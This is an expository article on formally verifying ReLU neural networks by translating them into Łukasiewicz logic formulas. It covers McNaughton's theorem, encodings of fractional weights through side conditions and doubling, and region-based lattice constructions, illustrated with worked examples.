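# Verifying neural networks by encoding them in Łukasiewicz logic, from binary classifiers to recurrent networks

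## Neural networks, their properties and Łukasiewicz logic

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that its output has a stated property for every input in some range. One way to do this is to rewrite the trained network as formulas of Łukasiewicz logic, a propositional logic in which a statement's truth value can be any real number from 0 (false) to 1 (true), rather than only 0 or 1 as in classical logic. *Neural Networks into Łukasiewicz Logic, with Applications to Formal Verification*, a July 2026 workshop overview by Preto and Finger, describes the basic correspondence. If the formula's variables take the network's inputs as their truth values, then the formula's truth value is the network's output. A question about the network then becomes a question about formulas, which programs called solvers can decide.

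Sandro Preto, of the Federal University of ABC in Brazil, and Marcelo Finger, of the University of São Paulo, have developed most of this method since 2020. It relies on a 1951 theorem and is exact only for networks that compute piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of finitely many flat pieces.

### What a proof adds to testing

Engineers test a network by running it on a finite list of inputs and checking the outputs. A wrong output reveals a fault, but correct outputs leave the engineer to guess how the network behaves on other inputs. The guess is often reasonable because the networks in question compute continuous functions, so nearby inputs tend to give nearby outputs. However, large weights can make the output change very quickly between two test points.

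Take a network with a single input x between 0 and 1 that computes

max(0, 1000x − 504) − 2·max(0, 1000x − 505) + max(0, 1000x − 506).

Three hidden neurons are enough to build a network whose output is 0 everywhere except between 0.504 and 0.506, where it rises to 1 at x = 0.505 and falls back to 0. A tester who tries 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 sees the output 0 all 101 times. A finer grid would catch this spike but miss a narrower one. With more inputs, fine grids soon become too large to test, since ten values for each of twenty inputs already make 10²⁰ combinations.

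Verification starts from a statement about the whole region, such as "for every x in [0,1], the output is below 1/2". If the statement is true, a proof of it covers infinitely many inputs at once. If it is false, as it is here, a single counterexample such as x = 0.505 disproves it, and a solver can often find one. The work in Łukasiewicz logic has concentrated on two properties: reachability, meaning that some input produces a given output, and robustness, meaning that a decision stays the same under small changes to the input. A proof establishes only the stated property, so a provably robust network can still give the wrong answer on a whole class of inputs.

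### Feedforward networks and binary classifiers

A feedforward neural network is a sequence of layers. The input layer holds the numbers x1, …, xn that the user supplies. Each neuron in a later layer multiplies every output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds the products and a further number called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum to produce its own output. A recurrent network, unlike a feedforward one, also feeds some of its earlier results back in. Training sets the weights and biases, and verification then treats them as constants.

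Two activation functions matter here. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is

ReLU(x) = max(0, x),

which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by 0. The truncated identity, TId for short, also puts a ceiling on the result:

TId(x) = max(0, min(1, x)).

Preto and Finger (2026), in *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks*, study networks that take inputs from [0,1], use ReLU in the hidden layers (those between input and output) and use the truncated identity in the output layer. They call these ReLU–TId networks. The restriction on inputs costs little in practice. Pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, for example, fits once one divides by 255, and the same goes for any measurement with a known minimum and maximum. Their small example has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron:

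- h1 = ReLU(4/3·x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1/2)
- output = TId(h1 + h2 + 1/2)

For the inputs x1 = 1/8 and x2 = 1/2, the sum inside h1 is 1/6 − 1/2 = −1/3, so h1 = 0. The sum inside h2 is 1/8, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The output is therefore TId(0 + 1/8 + 1/2) = 5/8.

A binary classifier is a network that sorts its inputs into two classes, Yes and No. It has one output neuron, and Preto and Finger use the usual rule that an output of at least 1/2 means Yes and anything lower means No. The network in the example above therefore classifies its input as Yes. People commonly read such an output as the probability of a Yes, here 62.5%, but this is a convention, and the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the probability is accurate. The properties that Preto and Finger verify depend only on the numbers and the threshold.

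An even smaller classifier will serve as the running example from here on. It computes the distance between its two inputs,

f(x1, x2) = |x1 − x2|,

so that it outputs Yes when the inputs differ by at least a half. As a network it needs two hidden ReLU neurons and an output neuron that adds them:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- output = TId(h1 + h2)

For any input, at most one hidden neuron is above 0, the one that subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Two numbers in [0,1] are never more than 1 apart, so the truncated identity has no effect here. At x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.9, the hidden neurons give h1 = ReLU(−0.7) = 0 and h2 = ReLU(0.7) = 0.7. The output is 0.7, which means Yes. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the network computes the "exclusive or" of classical logic.

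A binary classifier chooses between two classes, whereas a binarised network has weights that take only two values, usually −1 and +1, however many classes it distinguishes. Preto and Finger's example has a weight of 4/3, so it is a binary classifier but not a binarised network. The running classifier happens to have only weights of 1 and −1 because it is small. Its inputs, hidden values and output still range over the real numbers between 0 and 1, so a logic with only two truth values cannot describe it directly.

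### The connectives and their truth functions

Jan Łukasiewicz devised a logic with three truth values in the 1920s. In 1930, with Alfred Tarski, he extended the idea to infinitely many, as Leuştean and Macovei (2025), in *Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training*, recount. Formulas consist of propositional variables X1, X2, … and connectives. Two connectives suffice as a starting point, negation ¬ and strong disjunction ⊕. A valuation v assigns a number in [0,1] to every formula and must obey these two rules:

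- v(¬φ) = 1 − v(φ)
- v(φ ⊕ ψ) = min(1, v(φ) + v(ψ))

φ and ψ (phi and psi) stand for arbitrary formulas. Once the variables have values, the rules determine the value of every other formula. The remaining connectives are abbreviations. In the table below, x is the value of φ and y is the value of ψ. The last column shows the results for x = 0.9 and y = 0.6.

| Connective | Abbreviates | Truth value | At 0.9 and 0.6 |
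|---|---|---|---|
| ¬φ (negation) | basic | 1 − x | 0.1 |
| φ ⊕ ψ (strong disjunction) | basic | min(1, x + y) | 1 |
| φ ⊙ ψ (strong conjunction) | ¬(¬φ ⊕ ¬ψ) | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0.5 |
| φ → ψ (implication) | ¬φ ⊕ ψ | min(1, 1 − x + y) | 0.7 |
| φ ⊖ ψ (truncated subtraction) | φ ⊙ ¬ψ | max(0, x − y) | 0.3 |
| φ ∨ ψ (maximum) | ¬(¬φ ⊕ ψ) ⊕ ψ | max(x, y) | 0.9 |
| φ ∧ ψ (minimum) | ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ) | min(x, y) | 0.6 |
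| φ ↔ ψ (bi-implication) | (φ → ψ) ∧ (ψ → φ) | 1 − max(x − y, y − x) | 0.7 |

When x and y are 0 or 1, these values agree with the classical truth tables for connectives such as "not", "or" and "and". Between 0 and 1, the two conjunctions, ⊙ and ∧, can give different values, as can the two disjunctions, ⊕ and ∨. Logicians want the extra conjunction, ⊙, because it captures the intuition that using a partly true hypothesis twice may yield a different degree of truth from using it once, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*. Repeating a statement of value 0.9 lowers the value to 0.8 with ⊙ but leaves it at 0.9 with ∧. The logic suits neural networks because ⊕ is addition with a ceiling at 1 and ⊖ is subtraction with a floor at 0, and a neuron does little more than add, subtract and cut off the result.

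A valuation satisfies a formula when it gives the formula the value 1. A formula is satisfiable when some valuation satisfies it, and a set of premises entails a conclusion when every valuation that satisfies all the premises also satisfies the conclusion. Satisfiability is therefore suited to asking whether an input with a given property exists, and entailment to claims about all inputs.

Implication and bi-implication matter most in such questions because they express comparisons between numbers. If φ has value x and ψ has value y, then φ → ψ has value min(1, 1 − x + y), which equals 1 exactly when x ≤ y. The value of φ ↔ ψ is 1 − |x − y|, which equals 1 exactly when x = y. Since a valuation satisfies a formula exactly when the formula's value is 1, adding φ → ψ to a list of premises adds the inequality v(φ) ≤ v(ψ), and adding φ ↔ ψ adds the equation v(φ) = v(ψ). When the comparison fails,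 the value falls below 1 by the difference between x and y. In the table, 0.9 exceeds 0.6 by 0.3, so the implication has value 0.7.

### The running classifier as a formula

The running classifier now takes one line:

(X1 ⊖ X2) ⊕ (X2 ⊖ X1).

The hidden neuron h1 computes max(0, x1 − x2), which is the value of X1 ⊖ X2, and h2 likewise computes X2 ⊖ X1. The ⊕ that joins the two terms corresponds to the output neuron. Algebraists knew this formula long before it was used to verify networks, and Leuştean and Macovei list it among the standard auxiliary operations of the logic, as its distance function.

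We can evaluate the formula at the same point as before, x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.9, using only the two basic connectives, ¬ and ⊕. The first half, X1 ⊖ X2, is ¬(¬X1 ⊕ X2). The value of ¬X1 is 0.8, and adding 0.9 gives 1.7, which is capped at 1 and then negated to give 0. The second half, X2 ⊖ X1, is ¬(¬X2 ⊕ X1). The value of ¬X2 is 0.1, and adding 0.2 gives 0.3, which is negated to give 0.7. The whole formula therefore has the value 0 ⊕ 0.7 = 0.7, which is the output of the network.

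The formula ¬(X1 ↔ X2) also computes the classifier, because X1 ↔ X2 has the value 1 − |x1 − x2|. Similarly, two networks with different weights or different numbers of layers can compute the same function.

### McNaughton's theorem

The match between network and formula was easy to find for |x1 − x2|. Whether one exists for a network with hundreds of neurons is less obvious, and the answer comes from a result that Robert McNaughton published in *A theorem about infinite-valued sentential logic* (1951). The theorem characterises all the functions that formulas of Łukasiewicz logic can compute. A function f from [0,1]ⁿ to [0,1] is the truth function of some formula if and only if it meets two conditions:

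- f is continuous.
- There are finitely many linear polynomials p1, …, pk, each of the form m1·x1 + … + mn·xn + b with integers m1, …, mn and b, such that at every point of [0,1]ⁿ the value of f equals the value of one of them.

Such functions are called McNaughton functions. The classifier in the running example is one. It equals x1 − x2 where x1 is the larger input and x2 − x1 elsewhere, so its coefficients are the integers 1 and −1.

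The easy half of the theorem is that every formula computes a function of the required sort. A single variable is a linear function with the integer coefficient 1, and neither replacing a function by 1 minus itself nor adding two functions and capping the sum at 1 introduces a jump, a curve or a fractional coefficient. The hard half is to produce a formula for any given function of that sort. McNaughton compared this task, in a footnote, to finding a classical formula for a given truth table. Unlike truth tables, which all have classical formulas, many functions on [0,1]ⁿ have no Łukasiewicz formula. The product x1·x2, for example, has none because its graph is curved. Mundici (1994), in *A constructive proof of McNaughton's theorem in infinite-valued logic*, later gave a proof that builds the formula, using little more than a classical theorem of Minkowski on convex bodies and elementary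 piecewise linear topology.

ReLU networks fit McNaughton's theorem because they compute continuous piecewise linear functions. Each neuron forms a weighted sum and then applies a piecewise linear function with one or two kinks. Composing these functions gives more linear pieces, but always finitely many, and the result stays continuous. The truncated identity at the end keeps the output within [0,1]. If all weights and biases are integers, then so are the coefficients of every piece, and the theorem guarantees a matching formula. *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) proves that every ReLU network with integer weights that maps [0,1]ⁿ to [0,1] has a formula with the same values, and that every formula has such a network.

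Continuity also explains the choice of Łukasiewicz logic over other fuzzy logics. Fuzzy logics allow degrees of truth and differ in how they interpret "and" and "if … then". In Gödel–Dummett logic, for example, the implication from x to y has the value 1 when x ≤ y and the value y otherwise, so with y fixed at 0.6 it drops from 1 to 0.6 as soon as x passes 0.6. The output of a ReLU network is continuous, so it never jumps like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Łukasiewicz logic is the only logic based on a t-norm (the usual kind of conjunction in fuzzy logic) whose connectives are all continuous.

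Training almost never produces integer weights unless it is constrained to, and the theorem does not cover networks with fractional weights. Preto and Finger give an example with the weight 4/3. Where both hidden neurons are above 0 and the output is below 1, as at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.75, the network computes 7/3·x1 − 2·x2 + 1. No formula of plain Łukasiewicz logic can express this piece, because 7/3 is not an integer. The more general functions that allow rational coefficients are called rational McNaughton functions, and expressing them in the logic requires an extra device.

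The other complication is that hidden neurons can take values that are not truth values. McNaughton's theorem applies to the function from inputs to final output, which lies between 0 and 1, but a hidden ReLU neuron has no upper bound. In the same example, h2 reaches 3/2 when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. In *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026) handle this by scaling the values down before translating. The running classifier avoids the problem because its hidden neurons never exceed 1, so each could correspond to a single ⊖.

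### From the theorem to verification

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts gave a logical description of neural networks in 1943, before McNaughton's theorem, for neurons that are either on or off. The link between Łukasiewicz logic and networks with continuous values came much later. Castro and Trillas (1998), in *The logic of neural networks*, showed that multilayer feedforward networks are equivalent to linear combinations of Łukasiewicz propositions. This is close to a translation into formulas, but a linear combination of formulas is not itself a formula. In 2001 Brunella Gerla described rational Łukasiewicz logic, which adds connectives for division. Amato, Di Nola and Gerla, in *Neural Networks And Rational McNaughton Functions*, then matched the functions of that logic with networks that have rational weights and the truncated identity as their activation function. Di Nola, Gerla and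 Leuştean extended the match to real weights.

These authors had uses other than verification in mind. Amato and his colleagues hoped that a logical form would make networks easier to interpret and reuse, and that networks could learn formulas from data. *Reverse Engineering and Symbolic Knowledge Extraction on Łukasiewicz Fuzzy Logics* (2016) also aimed to learn formulas from data. It uses a fixed pattern of weights for each connective, so any formula can be turned into a network.

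Preto and Finger's first contribution, in 2020, was an algorithm that writes piecewise linear functions with rational coefficients in plain Łukasiewicz logic, without division connectives, which allowed them to use existing solvers. In 2023 they published the encoding of reachability and robustness for binary classifiers and, with Felip Manyà, a comparison of solvers on the resulting problems. Their November 2026 paper gives a translation whose size grows only polynomially with the network, whereas the earlier ones could grow exponentially. They are cautious about the older hope of interpretability, conceding that large formulas are not necessarily readable for people, and see verification as the more immediate use.

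The correspondence also has uses other than verification. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, use it to determine when two ReLU networks compute the same function. For integer weights, and excluding some degenerate networks, they do so exactly when the axioms of the logic can turn one network's formula into the other's. Leuştean and Macovei treat training as a logical deduction and certify their implementation in the proof assistant Lean 4. The most recent verification work extends to recurrent networks. Preto's *Towards Logical Representations of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a first technique for them, limited to simple recurrent networks and presented as an initial investigation.

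## Writing fractional weights in the logic

Plain formulas cannot express the fractional weights of trained networks. Zhang and Bölcskei point out that computers store weights as finite strings of bits, so every stored weight is a rational number, and in the usual formats its denominator is a power of two. In the common 64-bit format, for example, a weight that prints as 0.1 is stored as 3,602,879,701,896,397 / 2⁵⁵. A practical method must therefore handle large numerators and denominators, but it can ignore irrational numbers.

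A plain formula cannot express even x/2. If all variables have the value 0 or 1, then ¬ and ⊕ can only produce 0 or 1, so no formula takes the value 1/2 at x = 1. Logicians have worked around this either by keeping the logic as it is and adding side conditions on the valuations, or by adding new connectives to the language.

### Representation modulo satisfiability

No formula has the constant value 1/2, but a formula can force a variable to take that value. The formula Z ↔ ¬Z has the value 1 exactly when z = 1 − z, which means z = 1/2. In valuations that satisfy this formula, Z therefore serves as the constant 1/2.

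Preto (2021), in *Semantics modulo satisfiability with applications*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Finger, turns this idea into a general method. A pair ⟨φ, Φ⟩ represents a function, where φ is a formula and Φ is a set of formulas that serve as side conditions. The pair represents f, a function from [0,1]ⁿ to [0,1], modulo satisfiability if it meets three conditions:

- For all numbers x1, …, xn in [0,1], some valuation satisfies Φ and gives X1, …, Xn these values.
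- Any two valuations that satisfy Φ and agree on X1, …, Xn also agree on φ.
- Every valuation v that satisfies Φ gives φ the value f(v(X1), …, v(Xn)).

Verification depends on the requirement that every input has a valuation. If the formulas in Φ contradicted each other, no valuation would satisfy them, and the other two conditions would hold trivially. Contradictory premises entail every conclusion, so a solver would certify any network as robust. If Φ ruled out only some inputs, a proof would not cover those inputs, with no sign of the gap.

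The requirement that the inputs determine the value of φ is redundant because it follows from agreement with f, and Preto and Finger omit it from their July 2026 overview. The conditions don't determine the values of the auxiliary variables. In an example from the thesis, the formula X2 ⊕ X3 with the side condition X2 ↔ ¬X3 represents the constant 1. X2 can take any value because X3 equals 1 − X2, so the two always sum to 1. Preto also studies a stricter definition that fixes the auxiliary variables, but finds the looser one sufficient.

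### Constants and division

From here on, nφ stands for n copies of φ joined by ⊕, so its value is n times the value of φ, capped at 1. To obtain the constant 1/b for a positive whole number b, Preto and Finger use a single variable, which they name Z_{1/b}, and one side condition:

Z_{1/b} ↔ ¬(b−1)Z_{1/b}.

Let z be the variable's value. The condition requires z = 1 − min(1, (b−1)z). If (b−1)z were at least 1, the right-hand side would be 0, so z and (b−1)z would both be 0, a contradiction. So z = 1 − (b−1)z, which gives z = 1/b. For b = 2 the condition is Z ↔ ¬Z, as above, and for b = 3 it is Z ↔ ¬(Z ⊕ Z).

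Any other fraction a/b between 0 and 1 can be written as aZ_{1/b}, with no further condition. This formula adds a copies of 1/b, and the sum never exceeds 1 because a is at most b. For example, three copies of Z_{1/4} give 3/4.

Dividing a variable takes slightly more care. The function x/3 has the representing formula Z and three side conditions:

- Z_{1/3} ↔ ¬(Z_{1/3} ⊕ Z_{1/3})
- Z ⊕ Z ⊕ Z ↔ X
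- Z → Z_{1/3}

The middle condition, which says that three copies of Z add up to X, determines z by itself only when x is below 1. At x = 0.6, for example, the equation min(1, 3z) = 0.6 has the single solution z = 0.2. At x = 1, however, every z from 1/3 to 1 solves min(1, 3z) = 1. The condition Z → Z_{1/3} requires z ≤ 1/3, which leaves only z = 1/3.

Even a single bad input matters, because solvers search for such cases. When checking whether x/3 can reach 1/2, a solver without the bound could choose x = 1 and z = 1/2 and wrongly report that x = 1 reaches the value.

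The thesis also describes such pairs geometrically. In this example, the three variables X, Z and Z_{1/3} span a cube, and the side conditions leave only the line segment of points (x, x/3, 1/3). The value of the representing formula is the middle coordinate, Z. Its coefficient is the integer 1, and the fraction comes from the slope of the segment.

### Large multiples by doubling

Written out in full, 1000ψ contains a thousand copies of ψ. The number 1,000 takes only four decimal digits, or ten binary ones, so the formula is exponentially longer than the weight it encodes. Any plain formula for min(1, 1000x) must contain X at least 1,000 times, because the function rises with slope 1,000 and the slope of a formula in x cannot exceed the number of times X occurs in it. This limit holds because ¬ only reverses a slope and ⊕ at most adds two slopes.

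Side conditions avoid the problem because they can give an intermediate result a name, which other formulas then reuse. For 1000ψ, ten new variables D0, …, D9 are enough:

- D0 ↔ ψ
- D1 ↔ D0 ⊕ D0
- D2 ↔ D1 ⊕ D1, and so on up to D9 ↔ D8 ⊕ D8

Each variable has twice the value of the one before, up to the cap at 1, so D9 stands for 512ψ. Because 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, the formula

D9 ⊕ D8 ⊕ D7 ⊕ D6 ⊕ D5 ⊕ D3

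has the same value as 1000ψ. If one of these terms has already hit the cap, the whole sum is 1, and so is 1000ψ.

The first definition contains two terms, the other nine contain three each, and the final sum contains six, for a total of 35 terms instead of 1,000. For n = 1,000,000, the total is 66. In general, the trick needs ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 new variables, where the brackets mean rounding down. For the numerator of the stored weight 0.1, that means 52 variables instead of about 3.6 quadrillion copies.

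### A neuron with fractional weights

A neuron that uses the truncated identity computes TId(p(x)), where p is a linear function of its inputs. Preto calls this a truncated linear function. Although the logic has addition and subtraction, we can't encode this function by writing down the terms of p one after another, because ⊕ cuts off every intermediate sum at 1, even if a later term would have brought it back down.

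For integer weights, Zhang and Bölcskei get around the cut-off by lowering the largest coefficient one unit at a time. If that coefficient is positive and belongs to x1, their rule is

TId(p) = (TId(p − x1) ⊕ x1) ⊙ TId(p − x1 + 1).

Repeating the step removes all the variables in turn. For instance, it turns TId(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1) into the short formula X1 ⊙ (X3 ⊙ ¬X2). But each step replaces one function with two, and Zhang and Bölcskei bound the length of the resulting formula by 2ᵐ − 1 occurrences of variables, where m is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For m = 20, the bound exceeds one million.

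Preto first proved that fractional weights can be handled at all by adapting this rule, with x1/b in the place of x1, and then replaced it by a construction that runs in polynomial time. It has four steps:

1. Collect the positive coefficients of p in one group and the negative ones in another, without their minus signs. The bias belongs to one of the groups too.
2. Find the smallest whole number β that is at least as large as the sum of either group, and divide all coefficients by β. Neither group can now exceed 1, whatever the inputs are.
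3. Write each group as a formula, using division and multiples as above. Call the formulas φP and φN.
4. Subtract and scale back up. The result is β(φP ⊖ φN).

The subtraction cannot go below 0 and the β-fold sum cannot exceed 1, so together they have the same effect as the truncated identity.

As a small case, take the sum 4/3·x1 − x2, which occurs in the first hidden neuron of Preto and Finger's example network, and apply the truncated identity to it. The positive group adds up to 4/3 and the negative group to 1, so β = 2. Dividing by 2 gives the coefficients 4/6 and 1/2. With Z1 for x1/6 and Z2 for x2/2, the formula is

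2(4Z1 ⊖ Z2),

and the side conditions are:

- Z_{1/6} ↔ ¬5Z_{1/6}, 6Z1 ↔ X1 and Z1 → Z_{1/6}
- Z_{1/2} ↔ ¬Z_{1/2}, 2Z2 ↔ X2 and Z2 → Z_{1/2}

At x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.5, the neuron should give 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. The side conditions force Z1 to be 0.15 and Z2 to be 0.25. Then 4Z1 is 0.6, subtracting Z2 leaves 0.35, and doubling that gives 0.7. Without the division by β, the logic would cut 1.2 to 1 before subtracting, and the result would be 0.5.

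The method increases the number of unknowns. This neuron has two inputs, but its encoding has six variables and six side conditions, and doubling would add more if the weights were larger. The growth is moderate, though. Once β and the new denominators are known, Preto and Finger put the time for writing the formulas at O((L + n log β)π), where L is the total number of bits in the coefficients, n is the number of inputs and π is the maximum length of a variable's name. If the numbers and names have a fixed size, as they usually do in software, the time is proportional to L. Truncated linear functions are also the building blocks for translating whole networks, including those whose hidden ReLU neurons have outputs above 1.

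### Logics with division and other extensions

Gerla's rational Łukasiewicz logic has a division connective δn for every positive whole number n, with the rule v(δnφ) = v(φ)/n. The function x/3 is then δ3X, and the neuron above becomes 2(4δ6X1 ⊖ δ2X2), without any side conditions. The formulas of this logic express exactly the rational McNaughton functions.

*Rational Łukasiewicz logic and DMV-algebras* (Gerla, 2012) defines division with two requirements: n copies of δnφ must add up to φ, and δnφ ⊙ (n−1)δnφ must have the value 0. The second requirement has the same purpose as the condition Z → Z_{1/3}. For example, if φ has the value 1 and n is 3, an incorrect value of 0.5 for δ3φ would satisfy the first requirement but not the second, because 0.5 ⊙ 1 is 0.5.

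Division connectives and side conditions can express the same things, so the choice between them is a practical one. In a proof about the algebra behind the logic, Gerla removes the division connectives by replacing each subformula that begins with δn with a new variable and imposing the two requirements on that variable. This is essentially a representation by side conditions. Conversely, Preto shows that a variable W takes the value of δsφ under the conditions sW ↔ φ and W → Z_{1/s}, together with the definition of Z_{1/s}.

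Gerla's theorem provides a standard form for writing the formula of a given function f. One chooses a whole number s that turns all coefficients of f into integers, cuts s·f into s horizontal slices of height 1, writes each slice as a plain formula, divides each by s and adds them up. For f(x) = 2x/3, s is 3 and the slices of 2x are min(1, 2x), max(0, 2x − 1) and 0, which gives δ3(X ⊕ X) ⊕ δ3(X ⊙ X). With a denominator like 2⁵⁵, there are too many slices to write out. In 2021 Preto knew of no algorithm that builds formulas in this logic, and expected one based on Gerla's proof to take exponential time. Zhang and Bölcskei have since published an algorithm that follows the structure of the network, with a Python implementation for integer, rational and real weights, but the formulas it produces can still become very long.

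Antonio Di Nola and Ioana Leuştean went further and allowed multiplication by any real number r between 0 and 1. In their logic, RŁ, a connective ∇r gives ∇rφ the value r·v(φ), and the formulas express all continuous piecewise linear functions from [0,1]ⁿ to [0,1] with real coefficients. Because there are uncountably many real multipliers, RŁ has uncountably many formulas, and no computer can handle the full language. Preto had found no computational study of the part with only rational multipliers, but *Notes on divisible MV-algebras* (2016) gives translations in both directions between a logic with rational multipliers and rational Łukasiewicz logic. Since stored weights are rational, RŁ offers nothing for them that Gerla's logic lacks.

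A third extension, Stefano Aguzzoli and Daniele Mundici's ∃Ł, adds a restricted quantifier over truth values. A quantified formula takes the largest value that can be reached by varying the quantified variable, so division can be written as maximisation. For example, the value of ∃Y (Y ∧ (X ⊖ Y)) is the largest possible minimum of y and x − y, which is x/2, reached when y is half of x. ∃Ł also expresses the rational McNaughton functions.

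Rational Pavelka logic, one of the systems that Heiman and colleagues use, adds a constant for every rational truth value to Łukasiewicz logic. These constants can express fractional biases but not fractional weights, because the formulas still have integer slopes. Logics with a product connective can express functions that are not piecewise linear, and they matter mainly for gated networks.

The table below draws on Preto's comparison of the systems. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. For coNP-complete problems, counterexamples are quick to check. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains both kinds of problem and is probably larger.

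| System | Addition to the logic | Functions expressed | Complexity | Solvers in Preto's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz logic with side conditions | none | rational McNaughton functions | satisfiability is NP-complete | existing and tested |
| Rational Łukasiewicz logic | division by whole numbers | rational McNaughton functions | validity is coNP-complete | none named |
| RŁ | multiplication by real numbers from 0 to 1 | the same with real coefficients | full language not computable | none named |
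| ∃Ł | restricted quantifier | rational McNaughton functions | satisfiability is in Σ₂ᵖ | none named |

Complexity is a reason to avoid ∃Ł and RŁ, but it hardly distinguishes the logics in the first two rows, since validity is coNP-complete in plain Łukasiewicz logic too. Preto and Finger justify choosing the plain logic mainly by pointing to its existing solvers and theorem provers.

This argument is weaker than it may seem. Preto's own experiments used a solver that passes the problem to Yices, an SMT solver, which decides logical combinations of constraints such as linear inequalities. Division by a fixed number is a linear constraint, so supporting δn would probably take little extra work. Formula length is the stronger reason for side conditions. Division connectives can only make a slope smaller, so a single formula of rational Łukasiewicz logic still needs at least a thousand occurrences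 of X to express min(1, 1000x). Keeping formulas short for large weights means naming intermediate results, which requires side conditions in either logic.

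## Translating a trained network into formulas

Every neuron that uses the truncated identity has a short encoding, but the hidden ReLU neurons in a trained network can produce values above 1, which are not truth values. Preto and Finger compare three methods for encoding a whole network as a set of formulas, which they call its "logical twin". One method divides the inputs into regions where the network is linear. The other two follow the network's layers and differ in how they bring the hidden values down to the range from 0 to 1.

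The example network with the weight 4/3, which Preto and Finger call E, is small enough to work through by hand with all three methods:

- h1 = ReLU(4/3·x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1/2)
- output = TId(h1 + h2 + 1/2)

### Region by region

A ReLU neuron is on when its weighted sum is positive, and it outputs that sum. It is off when the sum is negative, and it outputs 0. When the sum is exactly 0, both states give the same output. The output neuron has three states because the truncated identity can return 0, the sum or 1. Once we fix the state of every neuron, the output is a linear function of the inputs. Fixing the states also restricts the inputs to a region defined by linear inequalities, with one or two for each neuron.

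For the input (1/8, 1/2), the sum in the first hidden neuron is −1/3, so h1 is off, and the sum in the second is 1/8, so h2 is on. All inputs with these hidden states satisfy 4/3·x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 + 1/2 ≥ 0. For them, the sum in the output neuron is 0 + (x1 − x2 + 1/2) + 1/2 = x1 − x2 + 1. The network outputs this sum wherever it lies between 0 and 1. At (1/8, 1/2), the output is 5/8.

With two states for each hidden neuron and three for the output neuron, a network has 2^(number of hidden neurons) × 3 combinations of states for each output. For E that makes 2² × 3 = 12. Seven of the twelve are contradictory. For example, h1 can't be on while h2 is off, because x2 would have to be at most 4/3·x1 and at least x1 + 1/2, which is possible only if x1 is 3/2 or more. This rules out three combinations at once. An eighth combination leaves only the point (0, 0), which other regions cover anyway.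 Four regions remain:

| Region | Hidden neurons | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | both off | x2 ≥ x1 + 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | h1 off, h2 on | 4/3·x1 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 + 1/2 | x1 − x2 + 1 |
| C | both on | 7/6·x1 ≤ x2 ≤ 4/3·x1 | 7/3·x1 − 2·x2 + 1 |
| D | both on | x2 ≤ 7/6·x1 | 1 |

C and D have the same hidden states but differ at the output neuron, whose sum exceeds 1 in the interior of D. This list of linear pieces, each with the region where it applies, is called the network's regional format.

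*Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2025) gives an algorithm that computes this list layer by layer. After each layer, it checks whether each combination has any inputs left and drops those that have none. It also checks for neurons that stay on or stay off over the whole input range. Computers can quickly solve both checks as linear programs, which optimise a linear function under linear inequalities.

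The checks save a lot of work. A network with five hidden layers of ten neurons has 3 × 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 3.4 quadrillion, but Preto and Finger found at most 1,852 non-empty regions in random networks of this shape. When they arranged the 50 hidden neurons in ten layers of five, the maximum fell to 228. However, the number of regions rose so sharply with the width of the layers that they expect problems with networks of practical size, which are often larger.

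### Rebuilding the function by minimum and maximum

The regional format still relies on conditions such as "if the input lies in region B, use the second piece." Łukasiewicz logic has no connective that switches abruptly between cases, so the encoding selects the right piece using only ∧ and ∨, which compute the minimum and the maximum.

For each region, take the minimum of all the pieces that are at least as large as the region's own piece throughout that region. Then take the maximum of these minima. In E, the piece of region A is the constant 1/2, and the only other piece that is never smaller there is the constant 1, so the minimum for A is 1/2. The four minima are:

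- A: 1/2
- B: min(1, x1 − x2 + 1)
- C: min(1, 7/3·x1 − 2·x2 + 1)
- D: the same as for C

The encoding of E is therefore

Z_{1/2} ∨ (X2 → X1) ∨ φC.

The side conditions fix the variable Z_{1/2} at 1/2. The implication X2 → X1 has the value min(1, 1 − x2 + x1), which is the minimum for B. The last part, φC, encodes the truncated linear function TId(7/3·x1 − 2·x2 + 1) and needs its own side conditions. At (1/8, 1/2) the three parts have the values 1/2, 5/8 and 7/24, and the maximum is 5/8, as expected.

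Each minimum equals the network's output on its own region, because it includes that region's piece and none of its other pieces is smaller there. Elsewhere, a minimum could exceed the output, and then the maximum would too. For example, if the minimum for D consisted of the constant 1 alone, the whole formula would have the value 1 for every input. Including the piece from C prevents this, because that piece is at least 1 throughout D but drops below the network's output in A and B.

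The lattice property guarantees that such a piece always exists. It requires that for any two regions Ωi and Ωj, with pieces pi and pj, some piece pk in the list satisfies two conditions:

- pk ≤ pi throughout Ωi
- pk ≥ pj throughout Ωj

By the second condition, pk is among the pieces in the minimum for Ωj, so by the first, that minimum can't exceed the network's output on Ωi. E has the lattice property, as one can check for its twelve ordered pairs of regions.

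Not every regional format has the lattice property. Preto and Finger give a function with two inputs and five regions, in which the pieces p3 and p5 cross along a line through the interiors of both Ω3 and Ω5. No piece lies below p3 throughout Ω3 and above p5 throughout Ω5. At some points in Ω3, p5 is larger than p3 and the minimum for Ω5 is p5 itself, so the maximum returns p5 instead of the correct value, p3. Splitting Ω5 along the line where p3 and p5 cross repairs the format. Repeated splits of this kind always restore the lattice property eventually, but Preto and Finger leave an efficient procedure to future work.

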